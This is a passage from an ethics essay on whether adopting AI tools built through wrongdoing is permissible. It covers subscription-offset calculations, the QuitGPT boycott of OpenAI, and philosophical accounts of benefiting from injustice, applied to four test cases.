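| Revenue | Yes | Only through advertising | No |
| Usage data | Yes, within the contract | Yes | No |
| Growth figures | Subscribers and revenue | Users | Download counts |
| Respectability | Yes, if the use is public | Yes, if the use is public | Yes, if the use is public |

A research group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines sends the builder no money or data, but its download still adds to a public count. If the group publishes a study of deception that uses a Chinese firm's model, other laboratories learn that the model is good enough for serious research, and the firm can cite this in its marketing or in dealings with its government. The firm can also use the study to improve its next model. The group can avoid endorsing the model by explaining in the paper that it chose it because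 it needed the weights, but readers may still see the choice as an endorsement.

### What a subscription costs the world

Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, tries to estimate how much a subscriber would have to give to AI safety charities to cancel the harm done by the revenue from their subscription. Dickens expects AI companies to build a superintelligence eventually, thinks it has a good chance of killing everyone, and believes each subscription brings this slightly closer.

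Dickens' model needs four numbers. Let *r* be the increase in a company's valuation for each extra dollar of revenue, and *v* the extra spending for each dollar of valuation. Let *E* be what AI companies will spend in a year, and *H* what safety charities would have to spend to cancel all the harm. Then:

donation per dollar of subscription = *r* × *v* × *H* / *E*

For one month's subscription of $20, the calculation goes like this:

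1. Convert revenue into valuation. Investors in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round paid 36 times its revenue, but much of that price may reflect hopes for future products. Dickens takes the ratio for a typical startup, 7, as a middle estimate, so $20 of revenue adds $140 of valuation.
2. Convert valuation into spending. Dickens thinks that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation. At 10%, the $140 becomes $14.
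3. Divide by the industry's spending, which Dickens put at $66 billion for 2026. The subscriber is responsible for about one part in 4.7 billion.
4. Multiply by the cost of cancelling the harm. Dickens guesses that the AI safety community spends $30 million to $100 million a year, and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough. That gives anything from $300 million to $10 billion. At $2 billion, the subscriber owes 42 cents.

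With these middle values, the donation comes to about 2 cents per dollar. Dickens used probability distributions instead of single values and got a median of $0.06 and a mean of $0.87. On this estimate, a subscription probably does very little harm, but the small chance that it does a lot accounts for most of the mean.

The mean of $0.87 is somewhat suspect because it must depend on values more extreme than any in the post. With the highest values the post mentions for the first two ratios and for the cost of cancelling the harm, the formula gives 36 × 0.2 × 10 / 66, or $1.09. If no outcome exceeded $1.09 and half were below $0.06, the mean could not be above about $0.58. The spending figure also looks too low given Dickens's own assumptions. Dickens lists $63 billion of fundraising by three companies, and assumes that they account for half of the industry and that the money will last 18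 months. This implies spending of $84 billion a year, which would reduce every result by about a fifth.

Other people have reached very different figures for the donation that would offset a subscription. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that $10 a year to a fund for reducing catastrophic risks would more than offset a subscription of $20 a month. *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, written when GPT-4 was new, describes a decision to offset two years of fees by giving the same amount, $480, to two AI safety organisations.

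| Estimate | Donation per $1 of fees | Per year, on a $20 monthly plan |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comment | $0.04 | $10 |
| Dickens, median | $0.06 | $14 |
| Dickens, mean | $0.87 | $209 |
| One-for-one donation | $1.00 | $240 |

The one-for-one figure's author chose it as an obvious number that other people might also settle on, and did not calculate it. Dickens, who subscribes to Claude, rounded the mean up to the same figure and decided to give an extra $240 a year.

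The forum commenter had hardly calculated either, but suggested a simple method when somebody asked for one. It treats the $20 monthly subscription as a windfall for the company, and assumes that a given percentage increase in safety spending cancels the same percentage increase in spending on capabilities. With $65 million for safety and Dickens' figure of $66 billion for the companies, offsetting the subscription takes about a tenth of a cent per dollar, or 24 cents a year, so $10 would be generous.

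This method's results differ from Dickens' middle values mainly because of *H*, the cost of cancelling all the harm. The commenter's method in effect sets *H* at what safety work costs today, and Dickens sets it 10 to 100 times higher. Dickens admits to having "no clue" what *H* really is, and also that the model unrealistically assumes money alone could make AI safe. The valuation steps explain little of the gap, since Dickens' steps turn each dollar of revenue into 70 cents of spending and the commenter assumes a full dollar. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from whether one uses the median or the mean. An institute that spends $50,000 a year on AI would owe $3,000 by the median and $43,500 by the mean. People who care about expected harm should use the mean, but it relies on the most speculative part of the model.

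The industry's growth makes the result harder to interpret. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of about $50 billion by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), so total spending is probably well above Dickens' figure. Since *E* is in the denominator, each subscription now seems to matter less. But the cost of making a bigger industry safe has presumably risen too, and nobody knows by how much.

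### Whether a donation can cancel the harm

Giving money to balance a harm is called moral offsetting. Even with the right price, there are several reasons to doubt that it works.

One objection to offsetting a subscription with a donation comes from people who judge actions by their results. They argue that donors should give wherever their money does the most good, and that a ChatGPT subscription does not change where that is. If AI safety is the best cause, donors should support it whether or not they subscribe. *Donation offsets* accepts that this is "a decently good point", but replies that a public donation is a costly signal. It shows other people that the donor takes the problem seriously, which makes it easier for them to do the same.

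People who believe in moral rules make the opposite objection, that the donation does not make the original act permissible. Most of us would not let someone hit a stranger in exchange for paying for another stranger's operation. Dickens mentions this worry and leaves it open. It seems weaker when the donation reduces the same risk for the same people before anything has happened, because then nobody has to end up worse off. On that view, an offset suits the paid service much better than the face-search tool, because a gift to a privacy charity does not help the people whose photographs the company took.

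The donation also offsets nothing if the donor was already going to give that $240 to AI safety. Large funders may already support the best projects, so a small gift may do less good than the average dollar, which Dickens' model relies on. Some users would like to pay only for a company's safety research, but the company could respond by spending less of its other money on safety.

There may be no harm to offset. A reply to *Donation offsets* argued that steady product income might make a lab less reckless by reducing its dependence on impatient investors. Dickens considers the possibility that giving Anthropic money is good because it is the least unsafe company, but suspects that speeding it up is bad. He also sees no strong reason to expect extra revenue to increase spending on alignment. OpenAI's recent performance does not support the idea that product income makes a lab less reckless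 either. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was running nearly 20% below its internal projections, and a company in that position has reason to hurry, regardless of where its money comes from.

### The negligible share

Most users would argue more simply that $240 is too little to matter, since OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and $240 is about one part in 200 million of that.

A tiny share of an enormous harm can still be serious. On Dickens' middle values, a $240 subscription accounts for about one part in 400 million of a year's spending. If, purely for illustration, the year's spending raised the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, that would mean 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. The subscriber's proportional share would be a fifth of a death, which is not negligible. The calculation depends on an invented risk and assumes that harm rises in proportion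 to spending, but the subscription's small size does not by itself answer the objection.

By the same arithmetic, even a tiny chance that the institute prevents a disaster counts too. People who dismiss their contribution to the danger because it is small cannot consistently defend the subscription by pointing to an equally small contribution to safety.

A better version of the defence is that refusing changes nothing. When a company is short of chips, the capacity one customer gives up may go to another, so the company loses no revenue. The company may also make its larger purchases in steps, such as a whole data centre at a time. One cancellation will almost certainly not stop a data centre from being built, though a great many might. Each person who cancels therefore has a very small chance of being the one whose cancellation stops it.

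If thousands of people each keep paying because they think their own share is negligible, the builder still receives a significant sum. By withholding their fees together in a boycott, they might achieve what none of them could alone, and they can tie the boycott to a demand.

### QuitGPT

The largest recent attempt is QuitGPT, a campaign that began in January 2026 to get people to leave ChatGPT. It started after records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. QuitGPT's website also objected to the US immigration agency ICE's use of a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. It accused OpenAI of funding opposition to state regulation of AI, preparing to add advertisements, encouraging emotional dependence on chatbots, and abandoning its mission as a nonprofit. The organisers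 promised to stop the campaign if OpenAI's executives stopped donating to Trump, Republicans and the technology industry's political fund.

The QuitGPT campaign grew quickly after 28 February, when OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US Department of War. Hours earlier, the department's talks with Anthropic had collapsed over limits on military use. QuitGPT's organisers also began demanding that OpenAI bar anyone from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

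The organisers' counts of supporters are large but do not measure cancellations. In the campaign's early weeks, TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that, according to the organisers, more than 17,000 people had pledged on the campaign's website that they had cancelled or would cancel. By early March the organisers claimed 1.5 million participants, but Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explained that this included people who had only shared a message or registered. In June the site listed four million supporters. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported that this figure combined signatures, social media shares and "credible app usage data".

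The organisers gave more specific figures in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information. They said that 4.5 million people had joined, and estimated that the campaign had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Psst.org had not verified either estimate. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, so nobody could check the fall against a market price. At $240 a year, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million, so a $1.5 billion fall requires a very high ratio of valuation to revenue, about 31. That is close to the ratio of 36 that Dickens thought might mostly reflect hopes for future products. With Dickens' middle ratio of 7, the loss would be about $340 million.

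Independent figures do show a strong reaction to the military contract. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported data from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. On 28 February, US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from the previous day (the organisers have said "almost 600%"). New US downloads fell by 13% that day, and so did the number of Americans who used the app, though that number was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Two days after the announcement, daily use around the world rose by 3%. The 295% cannot be converted into a number of lost users without knowing how many people normally remove the app in a day.

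ChatGPT was already losing market share to rivals. Its share of the US market for mobile AI apps fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, according to *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026). Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) put ChatGPT at 38.7% of daily US users among the top seven apps in March, its fourth monthly fall in a row, and attributed the decline to competition. Over the same month, Claude rose from about 4% to 10%. That jump is harder to explain by the earlier trend, and some of it probably came from anger at OpenAI and approval of Anthropic's refusal, though the analytics company Similarweb warned that other factors may have contributed.

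OpenAI kept growing anyway. It had passed a billion users by August. Its goal had been to do so early in the year, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) attributed the delay to competition. By December it had 100 million paying subscribers, up from 50 million in February. Faisal notes that the February number left out business plans, so the real increase was smaller. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott, but nobody can tell by how much.

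OpenAI did not publicly respond to the campaign in its first weeks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a statement about the military contract that the company had built "technical safeguards" into it to prevent abuse. Many people doubted this, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that the claim helped fuel the boycott. In a memo to staff, Altman conceded that the announcement had looked sloppy and opportunistic, according to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*. This concession was about how the deal looked and met neither of the organisers' demands, though they treat it as a sign that pressure works. It is also hard to credit to the campaign, because employees and journalists were criticising the deal at the same time.

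Alberto estimated the effect of a much bigger boycott. If 10 million users left and 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about $10 million a month, or $120 million a year. That is 0.4% of the $30 billion it then hoped to earn in 2026. Alberto also considers an experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which a committed minority overturned a convention in groups of 20 people once it reached 25% of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's users at the time would have been 225 million people. Alberto admits the comparison is loose, because the experiment concerned social conventions and people can change chatbots whenever they like. A boycott can also succeed without destroying a company, as long as it makes some particular conduct cost the company more than it is worth.

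### Should safety-minded people join?

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argues that successful boycotts are narrow and easy, with a clear target and good alternatives. In the forum discussion *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* (2026), Dickens replied that this was not a strong case. Bregman's post gave one example, the Montgomery bus boycott, and no evidence that it was an important cause of the end of segregation. Dickens still would not discourage anyone from joining the boycott, because he thinks it would be good for the world if OpenAI earned less.

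Other forum users have argued that refusing to pay makes warnings about AI more credible. Animal-rights campaigners are usually vegetarian, and some climate campaigners do not fly. This is the same costly-signal argument made for donations, except that the boycotter gives up something useful instead of money. Someone who turns down a popular product also gets asked why, and can then explain.

People who boycott the best models lose productivity and some of their understanding of AI. The lost understanding matters most for people whose opinions about AI are influential. Refusing on principle to use a model would not make a safety institute's warnings about it sound more credible to a parliament. *Donation offsets* goes further and says it would be "quite bad for the world" if conscientious people stopped using these tools, since they would fall behind in alignment and policy work. An institute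 could limit the loss by paying for the model where its research needs it and using something else for routine office work.

On the forum, critics of boycotts also argue that publicity about personal subscriptions might draw attention away from lobbying. They say that one person's $20 makes almost no difference, while laws and safety standards could make a large one. The concern about time and attention is fair, but cancelling takes a minute, and QuitGPT seems to have interested many people in AI policy who had not thought about it before. A boycott also competes much less with lobbying if it includes a policy demand.

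Where the money goes next is a bigger problem for people worried about the race to build stronger AI. QuitGPT's site listed Claude, Gemini and some smaller services as alternatives. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the result. Moving to Claude works for someone who objects to OpenAI's political donations or its military contract, but someone who objects to the race has moved their money to another company in it, and may have strengthened one that was behind. Eight months later, the MisAnthropic statement called Anthropic an unsafe company.

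The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus avoids this problem by boycotting the whole technology, which helps no rival. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading companies are knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent or a serious plan. He fears catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and attacks on infrastructure, though he does not expect extinction. But a boycott this broad is difficult, and it would deprive the institute of most of the tools it needs.

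A boycott by safety researchers alone could not do an AI company much financial harm. If 1,000 people, roughly as many as signed the statement against Anthropic in its first week, each gave up a $240-a-year subscription, the company would lose $240,000 a year, a negligible sum for it. The company benefits more from their respectability, especially when it is recruiting or talking to governments. They could withhold that by refusing joint projects and endorsements, even if some of them kept paying for the model. To put pressure on the company, they would also have to say what would end the boycott. QuitGPT's demand about donations was clear enough for OpenAI to meet if it wished. Marcus would end his boycott when the companies "get their house in order", a condition that is much harder to verify.

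## Whether it is wrong to benefit from a wrong already done

A boycott can only put pressure on a builder that still exists. The gang that built the abandoned program has broken up, so the security charity cannot help the gang by using the program to train fraud filters. Using it can still seem wrong, because the charity would be benefiting from the theft of the letters that the gang trained the program on.

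Many people have felt uneasy at work about benefiting from a wrong they did not commit. Suppose a company unjustly fires a senior employee who was next in line for promotion, and offers the promotion to a colleague. Accepting it can feel wrong even though the colleague had no part in the firing and turning it down will not get the employee rehired.

### Appropriation and cooperation

Kaveny (2000), in *Appropriation of Evil*, uses the promotion to introduce a category that she thinks Catholic moral theology had overlooked. She defines appropriation as making use of the fruits or by-products of someone else's wrongful act for one's own purposes. It is the mirror image of cooperation, in which a decent person's act contributes to someone else's wrongdoing.

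Cooperation and appropriation can look alike, because people who cooperate usually get something out of it. Kaveny's example is a servant who delivers a letter arranging his employer's affair. The servant earns wages for the delivery, but he would still earn them if the employer called the affair off, so he cooperates with the affair without appropriating any benefit from it. By contrast, the promoted colleague has her new job only because of the firing.

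Some people both benefit from a past wrong and encourage new ones. If a man steals rare medicine for his sick wife and she takes it, she benefits from the theft and may also encourage him to steal again. Similarly, a safety institute that subscribes to a model trained on pirated books benefits from the piracy and may encourage more of it.

Kaveny rejects the view that appropriation is a problem only when it is really cooperation. On that view, the charity does no harm if it cannot help the gang. She replies that asking whether the colleague "helps" her employer misses what troubles the colleague, because the employer may have no plan to fire anyone else. She adds that making good use of a wrong gives the wrongdoer an excuse for it. Her deeper answer concerns the user's own character, which matters most with tools for surveillance and attack.

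These replies show that the charity faces a separate question, but they don't show that the answer is ever no. The point about excuses is no longer persuasive once the gang has gone, though it applies well to a company that is still operating, which can defend how it got its data by pointing to the safety research its model supports. Not everyone accepts the new category. *Cooperation with past evil and use of cell-lines derived from aborted fetuses* uses the name "cooperation with past evil" for a rival approach that keeps the older vocabulary. Mominee and Bellocq (2023) survey theologians who assessed certain vaccines under both headings.

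### Time and the number of hands

Watt gives a fuller account of when appropriation is wrong. She thinks a daughter should not pay her college fees with money her father made from crime. Taking it would suggest to him that she accepts his crimes or is willing to overlook them. If he committed them to provide for her, she would also be helping him achieve what he ultimately wanted.

If he leaves her the money in his will, Watt thinks she may perhaps accept it, because he can no longer be misled. She should still take care not to mislead other people. Her own children are even less likely to do wrong by inheriting what is left. The more people a benefit passes through after the wrong, the less likely it is that accepting it sends a bad message, unless those people are part of an organised system.

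The proviso matters for AI. A broker who buys stolen data from hackers and sells it to model developers is an intermediary, but is also part of the trade, so buying through the broker does not make the developers less culpable. A volunteer who finds the gang's program on a seized computer and passes it to the charity is not part of any trade.

In Watt's account, the passage of time matters mainly because it leaves fewer people whom the act could mislead or encourage. Using the program a month after the gang broke up would therefore not be much worse than using it ten years later. The owners of the letters might take the charity's use of the program as indifference to what happened to them, but the charity could write to them and explain.

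But the message the charity sends by using the program cannot fully explain the objection. If the charity used the program in secret, it would send no message, yet most people who objected to the use would object at least as much. They may object because the victims are still worse off while someone else is better off.

### When the beneficiary pays

In *A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable*, the philosopher Daniel Butt defends the beneficiary-pays principle. It holds that people who benefit from a wrong, even if they never asked to, can acquire a duty to the victims to help repair it.

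Unterreiner's *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* quotes his best-known illustration at length. Four people live on separate plots on an island and see little of each other. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. B, C and D work five hours a day and grow 200 each. Then D secretly diverts the underground river, hoping to water her own land, but the water goes to B instead. B harvests 400 kilos, while C and D harvest nothing. D kills herself, and C will die unless someone gives her 200 kilos.

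In Butt's example, A has 500 kilos of food to spare and B has 200. Butt argues that B should feed C, even though A is much richer and B did nothing wrong, because B's surplus came from the wrong that ruined C.

His main reason is consistency. If you tell a child that the neighbourhood bully should never have thrown her ball over your fence, but then refuse to give it back, you undermine your own condemnation. Returning the ball would leave you no worse off than if the bully had left it alone.

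The principle has three limits. The victim should first seek compensation from the wrongdoer, and turns to the beneficiary only if the wrongdoer can't pay. The beneficiary never owes more than they gained, and never owes more than the victim lost. If *g* is the gain and *l* is the loss that nobody has made good, the beneficiary owes the smaller of the two:

payment = min(*g*, *l*)

Suppose the charity would otherwise have spent $30,000 on getting people to write realistic fraudulent letters, and using the gang's program costs it $5,000, so it gains $25,000. If it can trace the owners of the stolen letters and their remaining losses are $8,000, it owes them $8,000. If their remaining losses are $60,000, it owes them $25,000.

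Butt admits that not everyone shares the intuition behind the principle. In another of his examples, your neighbour pays a gardener £1,000 to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock. An enemy of hers swaps the instructions, and the gardener cuts your hedge instead. You had been planning to order the same peacock and have £1,000 ready to pay for it. Butt finds that audiences split over whether you must give the money to your neighbour. He therefore offers a weaker version of the principle, under which you would deserve blame for keeping the money even if nobody had the right to make you pay.

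The principle is least convincing when there is nobody left to compensate. Unterreiner imagines a regime that wipes out an entire ethnic group, melts its belongings into gold and gives the gold to other people. Since no victim can receive anything, the principle does not forbid a recipient from spending the gold on a swimming pool. It likewise implies that the charity would owe nothing if the owners of the letters were untraceable. That may seem acceptable for a charity, but less so for a marketing firm that finds the same program and uses it to sell holiday homes.

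Parr (2016), in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*, objects that Butt's principle is also unfair between victims. Suppose a thief takes equal sums from two people. She gives the first victim's money to a stranger, who innocently buys a circus ticket with it, and spends the second victim's money on wine. The principle requires the stranger to put the first victim ahead of the second. Parr thinks the second victim should not have a weaker claim because of bad luck in how the thief used the money.

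Parr accepts that stolen property should often go back to its owner, but says this has nothing to do with benefiting from a wrong. You would also have to return somebody's Picasso if a gust of wind blew it into your garden. This seems right, and it means the charity should give back the letters if it found them along with the program. It is less obvious that the letters' owners have a claim on the $25,000 ahead of people whose savings the gang stole. Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, defends the principle against this criticism, arguing that a beneficiary can have an extra reason to help a victim when the benefit and the harm come from the same source. This is easier to accept than a rule that always puts that victim first.

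### Benefits that the wrongdoer intended

Parr has a different explanation of why some benefits seem dirty. He compares two people who each have two eyes and could painlessly give one to a blind stranger. One was born with both, while the other was born with one eye and her parents stole the second from an unknown victim. If surgeons could do only one transplant, Parr thinks they should take the stolen eye. The strangers are equally blind, so the reason must lie in how the donors got their eyes.

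Deterring thieves explains part of the difference. But Parr thinks the stolen eye should still be the one taken even if taking it deterred nobody. He concludes that a benefit is morally tainted when the wrongdoer intended the recipient to have it, because keeping it lets the wrongdoer's plan succeed. Watt has a similar worry about the daughter who helps her father achieve his ultimate aim.

Parr would give a tainted benefit to victims of injustice in general, with priority for those who suffered most. It need not go to the victim of the wrong that produced it. To avoid waste, he does not require anyone to destroy a benefit that cannot be transferred.

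On Parr's account, the charity's gain from the abandoned tool is not tainted and is like any other piece of good luck. The gang intended to defraud people and presumably never meant to improve anyone's fraud filters.

Unterreiner thinks this excuses too many people. In his counterexample, a retired mob boss puts his profits in a trust for his granddaughter. When he dies, his corrupt lawyer embezzles the money and spends it on vintage cars and a chalet, which would have infuriated the boss. The view Unterreiner criticizes implies that the granddaughter's money would have been tainted but the lawyer's is not, yet the lawyer hardly seems more entitled to it.

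Parr could reply that he never said the lawyer was entitled to the money. The lawyer stole it, which is a separate wrong, and Parr allows that there may be reasons to share gains that come from luck. Still, the counterexample has the odd result that an extra reason to give up the money applies to the granddaughter, who did nothing, but not to the lawyer, who schemed to get it.

The account is also hard to apply to companies. Unterreiner says that cheap clothes are only a side effect of a sweatshop owner's pursuit of profit, so Western shoppers' clothes would not be tainted. But suppose a company copied books without permission to build an AI model that customers would pay for. The company wanted money, but it planned to get it by giving customers something useful, so the model's usefulness looks much more like an intended result than a low price does. Parr deliberately leaves open what counts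 as intended, and whether the safety institute's subscription is tainted depends on how he would settle this.

### Benefits that keep a harm going

In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens doubt that benefiting matters in itself. In their first case, Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft, and disappears. Susan clearly has to return it. In their second, a terrorist bomb sends two strangers into the same café, where they meet and later build a lucrative business. It seems far-fetched that the two owe the injured a special debt.

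What separates the cases, on their view, is whether keeping the benefit sustains the harm. They give two ways this can happen:

- The beneficiary holds something to which the victim has a claim, and nobody has settled the claim.
- The beneficiary gains from an unjust practice or institution that violates the victim's claims on it, and those claims remain unsettled.

A victim's claim can extend beyond the stolen object. If Bill keeps John's stolen car and gives Susan his own old one, John can claim Susan's car as a substitute for his, which lawyers call tracing. People can also benefit from a wrong when no victim can claim a particular thing. Suppose a law firm makes it harder for women to win promotion. Perhaps no particular woman can show that a particular job should have been hers, but the men who got promoted still gained from a practice that wronged the women. Barry and Wiens treat sweatshops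 similarly, arguing that shoppers who gain from the low prices should compensate the workers or press for reform.

A third party can end the duty by settling the claim. If Bill compensates John in full, Susan can keep her gift as far as John is concerned. If the women sue their firm, and it compensates them and changes its practices, the men no longer owe them anything. Similarly, if a court ordered a company to pay authors whose books it had copied, the company's customers would no longer owe those authors anything.

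In a harder case for this account, Wanda and Brent are the only candidates for a job. Hank steals Wanda's car so that she will miss her interview and Brent, who knows nothing about the theft, will be hired. Wanda had no claim to the job itself, and the employer treated both candidates fairly, so it is not obvious how Brent sustains a wrong by keeping the job, although many people think he owes her something. Barry and Wiens answer that everyone has a claim that others not obstruct their part in a fair hiring process, and that Brent should therefore at least offer to repeat the interviews.

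This gives the intuitive answer, but the answer depends heavily on which claims people have. Someone who thinks that a beneficiary owes something can look for a suitable claim, and an opponent can deny that it exists. The same difficulty arises with the stolen letters. Their owners plainly have a claim to the letters, but it is unclear whether they also have a claim to a program that learned its style from thousands of letters, as John has to the old car. If they do, the charity sustains the theft by keeping the program. Otherwise, it need only return the letters. Barry and Wiens accept that their test will often shift a disagreement without ending it.

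Barry and Wiens's main argument covers only innocent beneficiaries, who learn of the wrong afterwards. An adopter usually knows beforehand, and they suggest a much stricter rule for people who do. Under that rule, a man who learns that his promotion came from a discriminatory process should refuse it, even if doing so significantly harms his career and another man will get the job instead. How strict the rule is depends on how badly the victims are suffering. Barry and Wiens doubt that anyone must give up a very large benefit to avoid sustaining a very minor harm.

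### Choosing to benefit

In Unterreiner's account, the philosopher Avia Pasternak also thinks choice matters. She accepts the beneficiary-pays principle but adds a duty to victims not to benefit from the wrong done to them. Someone who breaches that duty by choosing to benefit can owe more than they gained. In her example, a company knowingly buys from a factory whose bosses violate their workers' rights. If the factory can't pay all the compensation, the company may have to pay the workers more than it made from the deal. On this view, the charity could owe the letters' owners more than its $25,000, because it knows where the program came from.

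Unterreiner objects that some of the people who gain most from an injustice are the ones who fight it. He calls them benefiting Samaritans. A newspaper that opposes an unjust president may win thousands of subscribers, and an anti-smoking campaigner's budget may grow as more people die of lung cancer. Both could have chosen other work, so they benefit voluntarily. It would be odd to make them give up the gain, and odder still to fine them for it. Similarly, if an AI accident brings a safety organisation a wave of donations, the organisation has gained from the recklessness it warned about.

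Pasternak could reply that the campaigner benefits from opposing the tobacco companies, not from what they did. But benefiting *from* a wrong is notoriously hard to define. Unterreiner mentions a commuter who buys a winning lottery ticket after an armed robbery on her train line delays her. She would not have won without the robbery, but nobody would call the prize the proceeds of crime. Unterreiner sets this problem aside, although a good answer to it might rescue Pasternak's view.

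Unterreiner's own solution is that people act wrongly when they voluntarily accept the benefits of an injustice and mainly intend to use the injustice for their own advantage. He illustrates this with a second campaigner, who does exactly the same work as the first but keeps a diary in which he celebrates each rise in teenage deaths because it will pay for his holiday in Cancún. Unterreiner thinks that the second campaigner owes compensation or should give up what he gained, and that the first owes nothing.

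He supports this with the doctrine of double effect, under which it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to intend it. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a military depot, knowing nearby civilians will die. Many people think this can be permissible, but that killing the same number of civilians to spread terror is not. The well-meaning campaigner likewise aims to reduce smoking and accepts a bigger budget as a side effect.

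The comparison is looser for the charity. The doctrine is about the effects of one's own act, and the theft of the letters is not an effect of anything the charity does. The only effect that could count as bad is the charity's own gain. Unterreiner's further claim still applies, that the wrong lies in using the benefit for personal enrichment, not in acquiring it. If the mob boss's lawyer had given the money to an anti-corruption group, he would still have been a thief, but would not have done the additional wrong of enriching himself from the boss's crimes. The charity easily passes this test if it uses the program only to stop fraud.

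Unterreiner admits he does not know how good the cause has to be. What if the lawyer gave the money to a school music charity that also taught his own children, or started a business that hired people who needed work? An AI adopter's aims are often similarly mixed. The institute may want a distrusted company's model both for its security work and to help its staff publish papers and win grants.

### Misjudging one's own motives

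Mixed aims make Unterreiner's proposal hard to use. The second campaigner's diary exposes him, but most people who deceive themselves leave no such record. A director who wants the institute to have the most impressive tools will find it easy to believe that the real reason is to protect the public. Unterreiner does not address this problem. *Intention, benefits, and benefitting from injustice* criticizes earlier theories more broadly for lacking an analysis of beneficiaries' moral psychology.

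Despite this objection, intention may still be what makes the difference, even if it is a poor thing to rely on when deciding about oneself. A good precaution is to remove the selfish reason and see whether the decision changes. The charity could promise its $25,000 saving to victims of fraud before it decides whether to use the program. If its enthusiasm then fades, it has learned something about its motives, and if it goes ahead, it has given up most of the gain that the other accounts object to. This precaution is harder to apply to reputation, because an institute can't easily give away the standing it gains from its research.

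More basically, one can think that the campaigner with the diary is a worse person than the other and still deny that he owes anybody money. Both did the same good work for the same salary, and the diary did not make the lung-cancer patients any worse off. Unterreiner relies on readers sharing his intuition about this case, and some won't.

### Whether innocent beneficiaries owe anything

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus, has challenged the idea of a duty not to benefit innocently from injustice. According to Aarhus University's summary, *The Benefits of Injustice and Its Correction* (2022) argues that the four best explanations of this duty would also imply that victims have a duty to take the benefits back. For example, if keeping a benefit undermines your condemnation of the wrong, then a victim who declines to take the benefit back undermines their own condemnation too.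 But few people think that a descendant of slaves does wrong by turning down compensation.

This is a serious problem for Butt's argument from consistency. It seems less serious for Parr, who could tell the recipient to give the money to someone else. The obvious reply for Barry and Wiens is that people can normally waive their claims. If John tells Susan to keep the car, she can keep it and nobody has done anything wrong. That reply works only if the duty rests on a claim, which brings back the question of what people can claim.

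In *What is the Wrong in Retaining Benefits from Wrongdoing?* (2019), Lindstad similarly finds deep problems in three recent attempts to justify the beneficiary-pays principle. So the theory is weaker than the intuitions behind it. Lippert-Rasmussen himself notes that innocent beneficiaries may still have duties for other reasons, such as being better off than the victims.

His challenge matters less for AI adopters than for people who inherit the benefits of colonialism or of old carbon emissions. Those people could neither control the wrong nor decline its effects, whereas the charity and the institute can decline. Someone could consistently deny that innocent beneficiaries have any duties and still hold that an adopter should not seek a benefit it knows came from a wrong.

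### What each account would require

To apply the accounts to the four test cases, we assume that the paid service and the downloaded model were both trained on books that their builders wrongly copied, that nobody has paid the authors, and that the charity can trace some of the letters' owners. Some people would deny that copying the books was wrong, and for them only the photographs and the letters raise the question.

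| Account | Paid service | Downloaded model | Face-search tool | Abandoned tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary pays (Butt's principle) | Nothing while the company can pay the authors | Nothing while the firm can pay the authors | Nothing while the company can pay the people photographed | Compensate the owners, up to the charity's gain |
| Taint (intended benefits) | Give up the gain, if the company intended it | Give up the gain, if the firm intended it | Give up the gain, unless that would be wasteful | Nothing extra |
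| Voluntary benefit (Pasternak's duty) | Refuse, or risk owing more than the gain | Refuse, or risk owing more than the gain | Refuse, or risk owing more than the gain | Refuse, or risk owing more than the gain |
| Sustained harm | Refuse, or help the authors get paid | Refuse, or help the authors get paid | Refuse, unless the harm is minor beside the benefit | Return the letters, and compensate if the owners have a claim to the program |
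| Use for oneself (intention) | Nothing, if the main aim is protection | Nothing, if the main aim is protection | Nothing, if the main aim is rescue | Nothing, if the main aim is protection |

Under the beneficiary-pays principle, the charity owes the most, because the gang can no longer compensate its victims, while the companies can. Yet the charity's case looked the least objectionable when the only concern was helping the builder. An adopter who worries about both contribution and appropriation can't avoid both problems by choosing builders that no longer exist.

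The accounts also differ more over the paid service than over the abandoned tool. For the abandoned tool, it would be enough under most accounts for the charity to return the letters, compensate the owners it could find, and use the program only against fraud. Pasternak's duty might still count against using it, but much less if the charity gave away what it saved. The accounts under which the charity owes nothing give no reason against taking these steps.

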